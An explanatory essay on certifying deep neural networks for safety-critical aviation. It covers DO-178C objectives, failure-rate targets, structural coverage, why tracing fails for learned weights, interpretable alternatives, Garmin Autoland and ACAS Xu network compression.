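# Can deep learning models perform well enough and still be certified as safe?

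## What certification demands, and how a deep network differs from ordinary software

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on evidence, that a product meets its safety requirements. No airliner may carry passengers without it, and makers of cars, railway signals and medical devices face comparable demands. A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour is learned from examples rather than written as rules by a programmer. Such networks can find a runway in a camera image or turn a pilot's speech into text. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) observe in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that classical programming can hardly support such functions, and that current certification standards developed around it over decades. Whether a network can perform these functions well enough and still be certified is therefore an open question in safety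 engineering. The question is most acute in aviation, where the demands are strictest and most explicit.

In certification, a specification states which outputs are correct for which inputs, precisely enough to check against. Verification means showing that a product meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification itself is complete and correct. A landing-gear warning that sounds at 50 feet, as specified, passes verification, but the specification fails validation if pilots need the warning at 500 feet. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" differently, for tuning a model on held-back data.) The operational design domain is the declared set of conditions, such as weather, speed and location, under which a system is meant to work.

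### From a function to a permitted failure rate

The safety assessment of an aircraft starts with a list of its functions, such as braking or guiding the aircraft to the runway. Engineers work out what would follow if each function stopped or went wrong, and they call each such outcome a failure condition. If guidance disappears during a landing in fog and the crew sees a warning, they can climb away and try again. If the guidance leads the aircraft to one side of the runway and no warning appears, everyone on board may die. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function.

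The main US guidance for large aeroplanes is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sorts failure conditions into five classes by their worst effect and limits how often a condition in each class may occur. The class also determines the assurance level, which is the rigour that a component's developers must apply.

| Class of failure condition | Effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Assurance level |
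|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to perform reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
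| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one event in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking the combined rate proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

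Rushby gives a second derivation of the same number. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. For none of a hundred possible catastrophes to happen in that time, each must have a rate below about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The number has not changed, although production runs now reach the thousands and aircraft fly more hours than this calculation assumes.

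Besides meeting the probability ceilings, a system must have no single failure that can lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement, so a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

This part of the process doesn't depend on how engineers build the function. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind near the ground. Its software may be very complicated, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Engineers can classify the failures of a neural network in the same way. The difficulty comes in the next step, when they must show that the component is good enough for its class.

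### Why software has no failure rate of its own

Valves and chips wear out or break at rates that manufacturers can measure, and engineers combine those rates to estimate how often a whole system will fail. Software fails instead when an input triggers an error in its design, and every copy then fails in the same way. A second computer running the same code therefore protects against a broken chip but not against an error in the code. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

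Engineers can test every case for a simple device, but the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex one may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The industry instead uses development assurance, in which developers follow a planned process to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible harm, the more of this work they must do. The rates in the table therefore apply to the failure condition, and a team writing Level A software does not have to show that its code fails less than once in a billion hours.

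Other industries use similar scales. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes ISO 26262 as the adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles. ISO 26262 has levels from A to D, with D the strictest.

Rushby points out that the targets are rates of failure, but the work developers do at each level concerns correctness, and they do more of it at the higher levels. He asks why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour, and finds the best answer in work by Bertolino and Strigini and by Littlewood. Software may be perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be sure that a given program is perfect, but a reasonable person can think it might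 be, and can be more confident of this for software developed to Level A than to Level B. That confidence can then be factored into an estimate of the probability of failure.

### What DO-178C requires

The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which a joint committee of RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe completed in 2011. The FAA's circular on its use, *AC 20-115D*, describes the guidance as objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 62 at Level C. The levels differ more in who does the checking. Developers must satisfy 33 of the objectives "with independence" at Level A, 21 at Level B and 8 at Level C. Level E has no objectives.

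DO-178C does not cover the question of what would be safe. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway's NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard, explains that it assumes the safety assessment has already produced a complete set of requirements, including every requirement needed for safety. Under that assumption, software that satisfies all its requirements is safe, so developers need only demonstrate correctness.

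The method has a good record. Holloway wrote in 2012 that investigators had attributed no fatal commercial aviation accident to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software worked as designed, but it acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The failure was in the requirements and the safety assessment, which DO-178C takes as given.

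Suppose, for example, that the safety assessment concludes that a crew must not unknowingly land with the wheels up. The software team writes a high-level requirement that the system shall sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down. From this they derive low-level requirements, which specify details such as which altimeter to read and how often. A programmer then writes a line of code that checks both conditions and sounds the warning if they are met. Testers write cases from the requirement, including 499 feet with the gear up, 501 feet with the gear up, and 499 feet with the gear down.

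The team records the links between all these items so that a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. How much of this chain the developers must document depends on the level. In *Explicate ’78*, a reconstruction of the standard's implicit argument, Holloway and Graydon (2018) find that Level D covers only the high-level requirements and the finished executable program, while Level C adds low-level requirements and the source code. Level B adds little new material but requires someone other than the author to do more of the checks.

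Structural coverage is the other main safeguard. After running the tests that they derived from the requirements, engineers measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The criterion tightens with the assurance level:

- Level D has no coverage criterion.
- Level C requires statement coverage: every statement runs at least once. For the gear warning, one test at low altitude with the gear up is enough.
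- Level B requires decision coverage: every decision also comes out both ways. Two tests are enough, for instance low with the gear up and high with the gear down.
- Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): the tests must also show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself. The gear warning now needs three tests.

The extra test can catch an error that the Level B tests miss. If the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and", both Level B tests would still pass, because the faulty line would sound the warning in the first case and not in the second, just as the correct line would. Level A requires a test in which only one of the two conditions holds, and there the faulty line would wrongly sound the warning.

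Holloway stresses that coverage analysis checks the tests and, through them, the requirements, and is not itself a form of testing. If some code never runs during the full set of requirement-based tests, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains something that nobody specified. Coverage analysis would reveal, for example, a forgotten line that silences the gear warning in a maintenance mode. Rushby adds that MC/DC indirectly forces engineers to write very detailed requirements, because tests based on vague ones would not reach all the branches of the code.

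### How a deep network is built

The basic element of a network is a unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive sum through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

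With weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, the inputs 2 and 0.5 give a sum of 0.7, so the unit outputs 0.7. Swapping the inputs gives a sum of −1.55, so the unit outputs zero. A layer is a set of such units that all receive the same inputs. A deep network has several layers, with the outputs of one layer forming the inputs of the next. Without the cut-off at zero, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which can represent only very simple relationships.

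The weights come from training. In supervised learning, the form that aviation projects mostly use, engineers collect examples with the right answer attached, such as pictures with the runway marked. The weights start at random values. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. Tambon and colleagues describe conventional software development as deductive, because programmers write the rules, and training as inductive, because it generates the rules from data.

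When the results are good enough, the engineers stop the training, freeze the weights and copy them to the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA distinguishes such "learned" systems from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and that its first approvals will cover only learned systems. A frozen network performs a fixed calculation and gives the same output every time for the same input, so randomness is not the obstacle to certification. This assumes that the move from the training computers to the smaller processor on board has not altered the arithmetic.

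### Where tracing stops

The gear warning is a useful comparison, although nobody would use a network for it. A network for this task could have two inputs, altitude and gear position, followed by two layers of 50 units each and a single output, for a total of 2,751 weights and biases. Engineers would train it on many examples of altitudes and gear positions, each labelled with whether the warning should sound, until it answered nearly all of them correctly.

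The safety assessment still leads to the same high-level requirement, and a reviewer can check that the examples agree with it. But the chain ends at the trained weights, because no weight stands for "below 500 feet", and the number 500 need not appear anywhere in the network. A reviewer can't trace a weight back to the requirement either. If a weight is 0.37, the only explanation is that training arrived at this value, together with 2,750 others, because the combination gave a small error on the examples. Vidot and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot use tracing to show that a network implements all of its requirements, whereas they can use it to justify each line of code in conventional software.

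The testers can still run their cases, and the network may pass them all, but they lose their reason for trusting the cases they did not run. The conventional program decides its output by a single comparison with 500, so a correct result at 499 feet is good evidence that it will also be correct at 300 and 412 feet. The network could be correct at 499 and 300 feet and still be wrong at 412. An engineer could check every foot of altitude, but not every possible camera image. Even a tiny grey picture of 100 by 100 dots, with 256 shades per dot, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

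For real camera functions, the requirement at the top of the chain is already incomplete. Vidot and colleagues give the example of runway detection, where no text or model can define every way a runway may look through different sensors and in different weather and light. Developers therefore gather millions of images and rely on them to complete the requirement. They must then describe the operational design domain thoroughly and show that the images represent it.

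The loss affects only part of the product. The program that runs a network is short and regular, mostly multiplication and addition, and a team can develop it under DO-178C like any other code. But the standard provides no way to examine the table of weights that the program reads. Regulators have therefore proposed learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process.

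### Why structural coverage loses its meaning

Coverage fails for a related reason. The code that runs a ReLU network is essentially one loop that computes each unit's weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. Any single input runs every statement in that loop. In a network of ordinary size, some units will have a positive sum and others a negative one, so the only real decision in the code has both outcomes in the same run. Because that decision contains just one condition, even MC/DC, the Level A criterion, adds no further requirement. A picture of random noise could achieve full coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the general point that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, and that a single test case can yield 100% coverage.

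The measure works on ordinary software because programmers use branches to handle different cases. In a ReLU network, the differences lie in which units are active and which output zero. Each pattern of active units makes the network compute a different formula, and a hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, though not all of them can occur. Testing could not cover them all, and engineers did not choose any of them to meet a particular requirement.

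The search for unintended functions also fails for deep networks. In a conventional program, an unwanted function often sits in its own lines of code, which coverage analysis can expose and a programmer can delete. If mislabelled or unbalanced data has taught a network to treat a wet road as a runway, that behaviour is spread over the same weights that detect real runways, so there is no separate code to find or delete. Vidot and colleagues judge that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent such effects.

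The argument from possible perfection, that software may contain no errors, is also harder to make for a deep network. A short routine for a gear warning may well be free of errors. An image network that misses one runway in a hundred on its own test pictures is certainly imperfect, and developing the surrounding code more carefully does not change that. Its developers have to argue from how often it errs and what happens when it does, which DO-178C lets software teams avoid.

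None of this amounts to a legal ban. Vidot and colleagues expect no change to the European regulation for networks trained before installation, since it essentially requires systems to perform their intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions, however they were developed. DO-178C is one accepted way of showing this, and an applicant may propose another that serves the same intent. Rushby considers this difficult in practice, because the standard does not state the intent of most of its objectives. In 2021 SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed how well existing aerospace standards fit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded, as an earlier industry study had, that traditional development assurance alone does not give enough confidence in such systems for use in aviation.

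## The argument that performance and verifiability conflict, and whether a deep network is needed

If the usual evidence for software does not carry over to deep networks, aviation may have to choose between what networks can do and what an authority can approve. The argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. Some functions reach their required performance only with deep networks. Required performance means how well a component must work, and how rarely it may err, for the whole system to meet its safety target.
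2. Certification demands evidence in proportion to the harm that a failure could cause.
3. Nobody can fully specify what such a network should do.
4. Nobody can prove a network of useful size correct.
5. No feasible amount of data can show that its failure rate is low enough.

If so, authorities could not certify deep networks for the most critical functions, and those functions could have either a deep network's performance or a certificate, but not both.

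The people who supply these premises mostly present them as research problems. SAE International's 2021 review found the existing standards insufficient, and SAE then outlined what a new standard would need. Tambon and colleagues come closest to the conclusion when they write that machine learning "cannot comply with the drastic security measures needed" in safety-critical systems, but most of their review covers methods that might change this.

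The fullest account of the premises is *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues in DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme whose certification group includes engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway SNCF. They write that engineers generally use machine learning for functions that no other technique performs equally well. To show how hard it is to specify such functions, they cite a dictionary that defines "pedestrian" as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. If the specification says "person" instead, someone must define "person", and the dictionary offers only "human". They also report that published proof methods mostly handle small networks. Finally, they apply a classical bound on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. For a model of a complexity they consider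 typical of deep learning, keeping that gap below 10⁻⁵ would take at least 10¹⁵ training examples. They call this approach correct in theory and intractable in practice, but note that researchers are finding tighter bounds.

Engineers often need a network for the same reason they lack a specification. If they could write down every way a runway may look, they could program a detector directly instead of training a network. Delseny and colleagues similarly argue that ambiguity is worst where machine learning excels, because the gap between the concept in the specification and the raw data is widest there. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is an exception, since it already works from look-up tables and engineers have proposed networks only to replace them.

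The conclusion also needs two unstated assumptions. One is that an authority could accept only a specification, a proof or a measured failure rate as evidence. The other is that the network must meet the safety target without help from the rest of the system. Each proposed response to the argument denies a premise or one of these assumptions.

| Way out | Claim it denies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
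| Simpler models, instruments and databases | The function needs a deep network (premise 1) | The alternative performs well enough |
| Approval on a measured record | Evidence must meet aviation's scale (premise 2) | A regulator accepts a comparison with human drivers or current practice |
| Choosing functions with a known right answer | Nobody can specify the behaviour (premise 3) | Such functions are worth automating with a network |
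| Formal proof, and training for provability | Nobody can prove a useful network correct (premise 4) | The proof covers the property that matters for safety |
| Statistical bounds | Data cannot show a low enough failure rate (premise 5) | The data resemble the conditions in service |
| Protective architectures | The network must meet the target alone | Another component can detect or contain its errors |
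| Learning assurance | Only specification, proof or statistics count as evidence | Careful work on data and training makes failures rarer |

Solutions to this conflict can undermine one another. Training a network to make its properties easier to prove usually reduces its accuracy, so it may no longer perform well enough to justify using it. A protective architecture can also make the network's quality irrelevant to safety. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), from the software company CLEARSY, describes a railway scheme in which a model proposes that the track ahead is clear and an independent controller checks the proposal against rules about gauge and curvature. Safety then depends on the controller alone, so the engineers need one good enough to ensure it.

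### Errors per frame and failures per hour

Whether a function needs a deep network depends on how good the component has to be. The accuracy figures that machine-learning engineers publish cannot determine this, because accuracy is different from reliability and safety. Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right. Reliability is the probability that a component works without failing under stated conditions for a stated time. Safety concerns the harm that follows when it fails. A landing aid that often switches itself off with a clear warning is unreliable but may be safe.

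Suppose that a runway detector processes ten frames a second and is right on 99.9% of them. It then errs on 36 of the 36,000 frames it processes in an hour. If any one of those errors could cause a crash, the detector would have to err on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁴ frames to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. But a single bad frame lasts a tenth of a second, and an aircraft barely moves off course in that time. The risk therefore depends on how the errors are distributed over time and how the system handles them.

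Suppose first that all the errors are missed detections, that they occur independently, and that the guidance computer continues from the last known position when one or two frames are missing. It then takes three misses in a row to cause trouble. The chance of this at any frame is 0.001³, or 10⁻⁹, so at 36,000 frames an hour it happens about once in 28,000 hours.

If the same 36 misses occur in a row, because low sun strikes the lens once an hour, the guidance computer loses the runway for 3.6 seconds. An airliner on final approach covers about 250 metres in that time, and a filter that bridges two frames cannot fill the gap.

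The errors could also all come from one runway with unusual markings, which accounts for one flight hour in a thousand. If the detector misses that runway in every frame but always finds the others, its accuracy is still 99.9%. No filter that compares successive frames can help, because all the frames of that runway are wrong. The system would need a different source of information, such as satellite positioning.

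Independent scatter is the least plausible of these patterns. A frozen network does not vary by chance, and consecutive frames look much alike, so whatever caused an error will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Missed detections are also easier to handle than false positions. If the detector places the runway 40 metres too far left for several seconds, a filter that looks only for gaps will pass the false position on.

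The failure rate per hour also depends on how often the component is used. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where they assume one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour. In the countryside, where they assume one obstacle an hour, the same detector fails 0.001 times an hour. They add that missing a pedestrian may kill someone, while a false detection causes needless braking, but the error measure used in training usually weights the two equally.

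In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022), members of the same programme, then compared actual models with safety targets. Using one example from the railways and one from cars, they found performance far short of what the safety objectives required. This complicates premise 1, because a deep network may outperform every alternative and still miss the required performance. It would then fail whether or not its behaviour is verifiable.

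### Deriving the required performance from the safety target

Engineers can also start from the safety target and work out what errors a network can be allowed to make. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area of an airport. A deep network detects No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and a conventional program determines whether to raise the alert. Because the pilots are still supposed to spot the signs themselves, the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor and sets a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

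Pai next uses a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could cause the failed warning, to divide the allowance among the parts of the system. Pai allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft encounters two No Entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, which fits the 12 frames the system uses for each decision.

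The program raises the alert if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of the 12 frames, in any order, so a failure takes 7 or more misses. If the network misses the sign in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the probability of failure is the sum of the binomial terms for 7 to 12 misses:

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 frames are misses. The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The model can therefore miss one image in ten and still meet the target of one failure in 5,000 operations. Pai also calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent test images to estimate the miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger error.

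This result depends mainly on the assumption that errors in successive frames are independent. By the same formula, a network that missed one image in fifty would fail less than once in a billion taxi operations, which no engineer should believe. Pai acknowledges that successive frames are correlated and that the assumption is therefore false, but argues that the formula only sets requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic sequences of frames.

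This defence holds only if engineers verify the requirement for complete approaches as well as the one for single images. Suppose one approach in ten takes place in heavy rain, and a network misses every sign in heavy rain but detects all others. It misses 10% of images, as Pai's requirement for single images allows, but it also fails on 10% of approaches, which is 500 times the permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Pai keeps that limit as a separate requirement, and checking it would reveal the fault. Pai's example also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the derived requirements too lenient.

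Even so, the method changes what premise 1 must establish. The required performance depends not only on the function but also on the severity of a failure, the other safeguards and the program that filters the network's output. Alecu and colleagues examine five techniques for reducing errors. One is combining successive frames, which they call temporal redundancy. The others are combining different models, monitoring the model, allowing it to give no answer, and conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. If such measures lower the required detection rate per image to nine in ten, a conventional sign detector might meet it too, which would weaken the case for a network.

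### Interpretable models on tables and images

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known challenge to the supposed need for black boxes. She argues that for high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation is usually a second, simpler calculation that approximates what the black box did, and the approximation can be wrong. With an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points score, a person can follow the model's own calculation.

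*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, doubts that such decisions ever require a black box, and notes that most people who use machine learning never try an interpretable model. The field developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's earlier rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts premise 1. Taken literally, it is almost impossible to satisfy, because nobody can search every possible model. A regulator could more reasonably ask for evidence of a serious attempt to build an interpretable model with similar accuracy.

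The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest on tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as age, blood pressure or altitude. A list of three rules that use only age, sex and number of earlier offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool used in US courts. For many years, ensembles of decision trees also matched or beat deep networks on most tables, though networks pretrained on synthetic tables have recently moved ahead on small ones. But an ensemble may contain hundreds of trees, which makes it too complex for a reviewer to understand. The success of ensembles therefore shows that tables seldom require a deep network, but not that a model simple enough to read will always be accurate enough.

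Images are harder because a single pixel has no such meaning. If the camera tilts slightly, the brightness of nearly every pixel changes although the runway hasn't moved, so a readable rule about individual pixels is useless. The program must first turn pixels into features such as edges, stripes and corners, which either engineers design or a network learns. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to identify a photograph's category from 1,000 options. A deep network failed on about 15% of the photographs, while the best competitor with hand-designed features failed on 26%, and the hand-designed approach never caught up.

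Delseny and colleagues make the same distinction between types of data. In their comparison of techniques, linear models are easy to interpret and suited to proof but perform poorly on complex problems with many inputs. Tree ensembles work on most data but are inefficient on images, where neural networks are effective. This is an expert summary, not an experiment, but it agrees with the ImageNet result.

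Researchers have also built more interpretable image networks. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as a particular beak or wing, and comes close to the accuracy of an ordinary network. A person can see which examples led to the answer. But many learned weights still determine which image patches count as similar, so a reviewer still could not trace that part of the code to a requirement.

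What Rudin means by "interpretable" is therefore different from what certification needs, though on simple tasks the two come close. A decision tree trained on the landing-gear warning would contain a line such as "altitude below 498.6 feet". A reviewer could trace that line to the requirement, see that the number should be 500 and correct it. The reviewer could also measure branch coverage again. But readability doesn't reduce the number of errors. If a readable model misses one sign in fifty, a reviewer may be able to say why, but the system still has to cope with the misses.

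### Replacing a network with a tree

Another proposal is distillation, which replaces the network with a simpler model, in this case a decision tree, trained to imitate it. Engineers run the trained network on many inputs, record its outputs, and train the tree to reproduce them. The network can label as many inputs as the engineers generate, so the tree learns from far more examples than the original data contained. The tree is a set of nested if-statements that a team can review and test like other code.

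Decision trees work for some control tasks with a handful of inputs, but they grow quickly when the inputs interact. Each branch of an ordinary tree compares one input with a fixed number. If the right decision depends on whether one aircraft is higher than another, a single unit in a network can subtract one altitude from the other and test the sign. A tree has to approximate that diagonal boundary with a staircase, and halving the error doubles the number of steps. With five interacting inputs and a hundred steps along each, the staircase can need on the order of 100⁴, or a hundred million, boxes. Engineers can avoid the problem in the aircraft example by giving the tree the altitude difference as an input, but for a camera image they would have to supply the features that the network was meant to find.

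Evidence for the network does not carry over to a tree, even a small one. A tree that reproduces the network exactly also reproduces its errors. If the tree differs from the network on some inputs, the network's test results do not apply to the tree there, and the engineers must test the tree separately to show that it is good enough. When they succeed, the network has served only as a design tool, and the function did not need a deep network on board.

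Reliable Robotics, which is building a system to automate an aircraft from taxi to landing, says it uses machine learning in roughly this way, to help develop conventional algorithms. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, told the NBAA, the US business-aviation association, "We don't use AI on the airplane." According to STAT Times' *Reliable Robotics gets FAA certification to fully automate aircraft*, the company's plan relies on existing regulations and needs no special exemptions. Despite the headline, the FAA had only accepted the plan, not certified the system. According to AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology* (2024), approval was expected the following year.

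### Landing without learned vision

Automatic landing is the clearest test of whether a function needs a deep network, because aircraft could land themselves long before deep learning. An instrument landing system (ILS) transmits two radio signals from antennas near the runway. The localizer shows how far the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and the glideslope shows how far it is above or below the correct descent path. On runways equipped for CAT III, the most precise category of ILS, some airliners can land and slow to taxiing speed without pilot input.

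Ground equipment limits where airliners can land automatically. According to Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, the company's airliners operate from nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have CAT III. The Wayfinder team concludes that an aircraft must be able to find the runway without such equipment if it is to land almost anywhere. The team chose a deep network because it considers hand-designed vision too brittle outside controlled conditions, but it offers no measured comparison to support that judgement.

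Its early results also show that recognising a runway is easier than measuring a position from it. The network, trained on images from a flight simulator, reliably detected the runway from several miles away and usually estimated the distance to within a few per cent. It did less well at estimating how far the aircraft was from the correct approach path. The team notes that an error of 0.1 degrees is large when the glideslope range is only 0.7 degrees either way. Five kilometres out, 0.1 degrees is nearly nine metres of height.

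Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, uses neither the ground antennas nor the camera. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the engine. The aviation magazine Twin & Turbine interviewed the engineers about how it works. The software scores airports by criteria such as runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, and the aircraft manufacturer sets the weights. The aircraft follows a satellite-guided path to the runway, and close to the ground a radar altimeter helps determine when to level off. Garmin had first tried satellite guidance alone, with mixed results.

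The engineers mention no learned component in their accounts of Autoland. In Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, they describe decision trees and weighting algorithms that they wrote after studying how pilots choose an airport. Test pilots reviewed the system's choices until they agreed with them. Garmin presents Autoland as a combination of autonomous technologies that it already had. None of these accounts explicitly rules out machine learning, but the design they describe does not require it.

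The FAA certified Autoland on its first aircraft in 2020. Its first emergency use came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The Air Current reports that two pilots and no passengers were on board and the system engaged automatically. Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) cites an FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

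Autoland therefore refutes the claim that landing without ground antennas requires a deep network. It follows surveyed runway coordinates from a database instead of perceiving the runway. On one demonstration flight, the aircraft touched down slightly off the painted centreline because the paint did not match those coordinates. As described, Autoland also cannot detect a vehicle or another aircraft on the runway. It broadcasts an emergency call on the radio, and others are expected to clear the way. This is reasonable in a rare emergency, but an airline could not rely on it for daily flights.

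The same substitution made driverless metros possible. Delseny and colleagues note that automatic metros have run since the 1980s without machine learning and with end-to-end certification. These metros need new trains, new infrastructure and a controlled environment. Newer projects aim to run driverless trains on open lines, in some cases without changing the tracks or signals. An on-board system must then read signals made for human drivers and detect obstacles that no database lists, and the railways are turning to machine learning for these tasks.

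## Whether the required behaviour can be written down

Premise 3, that nobody can fully specify what a deep network should do, is true of only some functions. Nobody can write down every way an obstacle on a railway line may look to a camera. But for aircraft collision avoidance, engineers have already computed the right advisory for every situation on a long list, and the network only has to reproduce those advisories.

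### Collision avoidance, where the answers already exist

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. ACAS Xa is for airliners and gives vertical advisories, while ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and adds advisories to turn left or right.

The developers of ACAS X computed its advice rather than writing it by hand. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory has a partly random effect on the situation, and near-collisions and needless alerts incur penalties. A computer then filled a table with a score Q(s, a) for every advisory a in every listed situation s. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the highest score.

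*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table for horizontal advisories in ACAS Xu. Seven values define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right.

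The table holds five scores for each of 120 million situations. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. It would have to be smaller than about 120 megabytes to fit on older avionics computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores. The network takes up only 2.4 megabytes and chooses a different advisory from the table in about 2% of the listed situations. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory in more than 6%.

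For such a network, the specification is the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) studies HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advisories, and requires each network's output to agree with the table in every listed situation. HCAS has about 2.2 million situations and VCAS about 36 million, so a computer can check them all. The team trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake, but here the list is complete and the networks have nothing else to learn. The networks agreed with the table in 99.65% of situations for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS, and a small lookup table can supply the remaining answers.

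The specification is complete only for the situations on the list. HCAS lists 41 bearings, on average nine degrees apart, and the program rounds the bearing in a real encounter to the nearest one listed. An intruder 20,000 feet away can be about 1,600 feet to the side of its listed position. The open systems are also much smaller than the real ones. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. At a similar spacing, the full standard would need about 1.2 billion situations in each part of the table, compared with 53,792 in HCAS.

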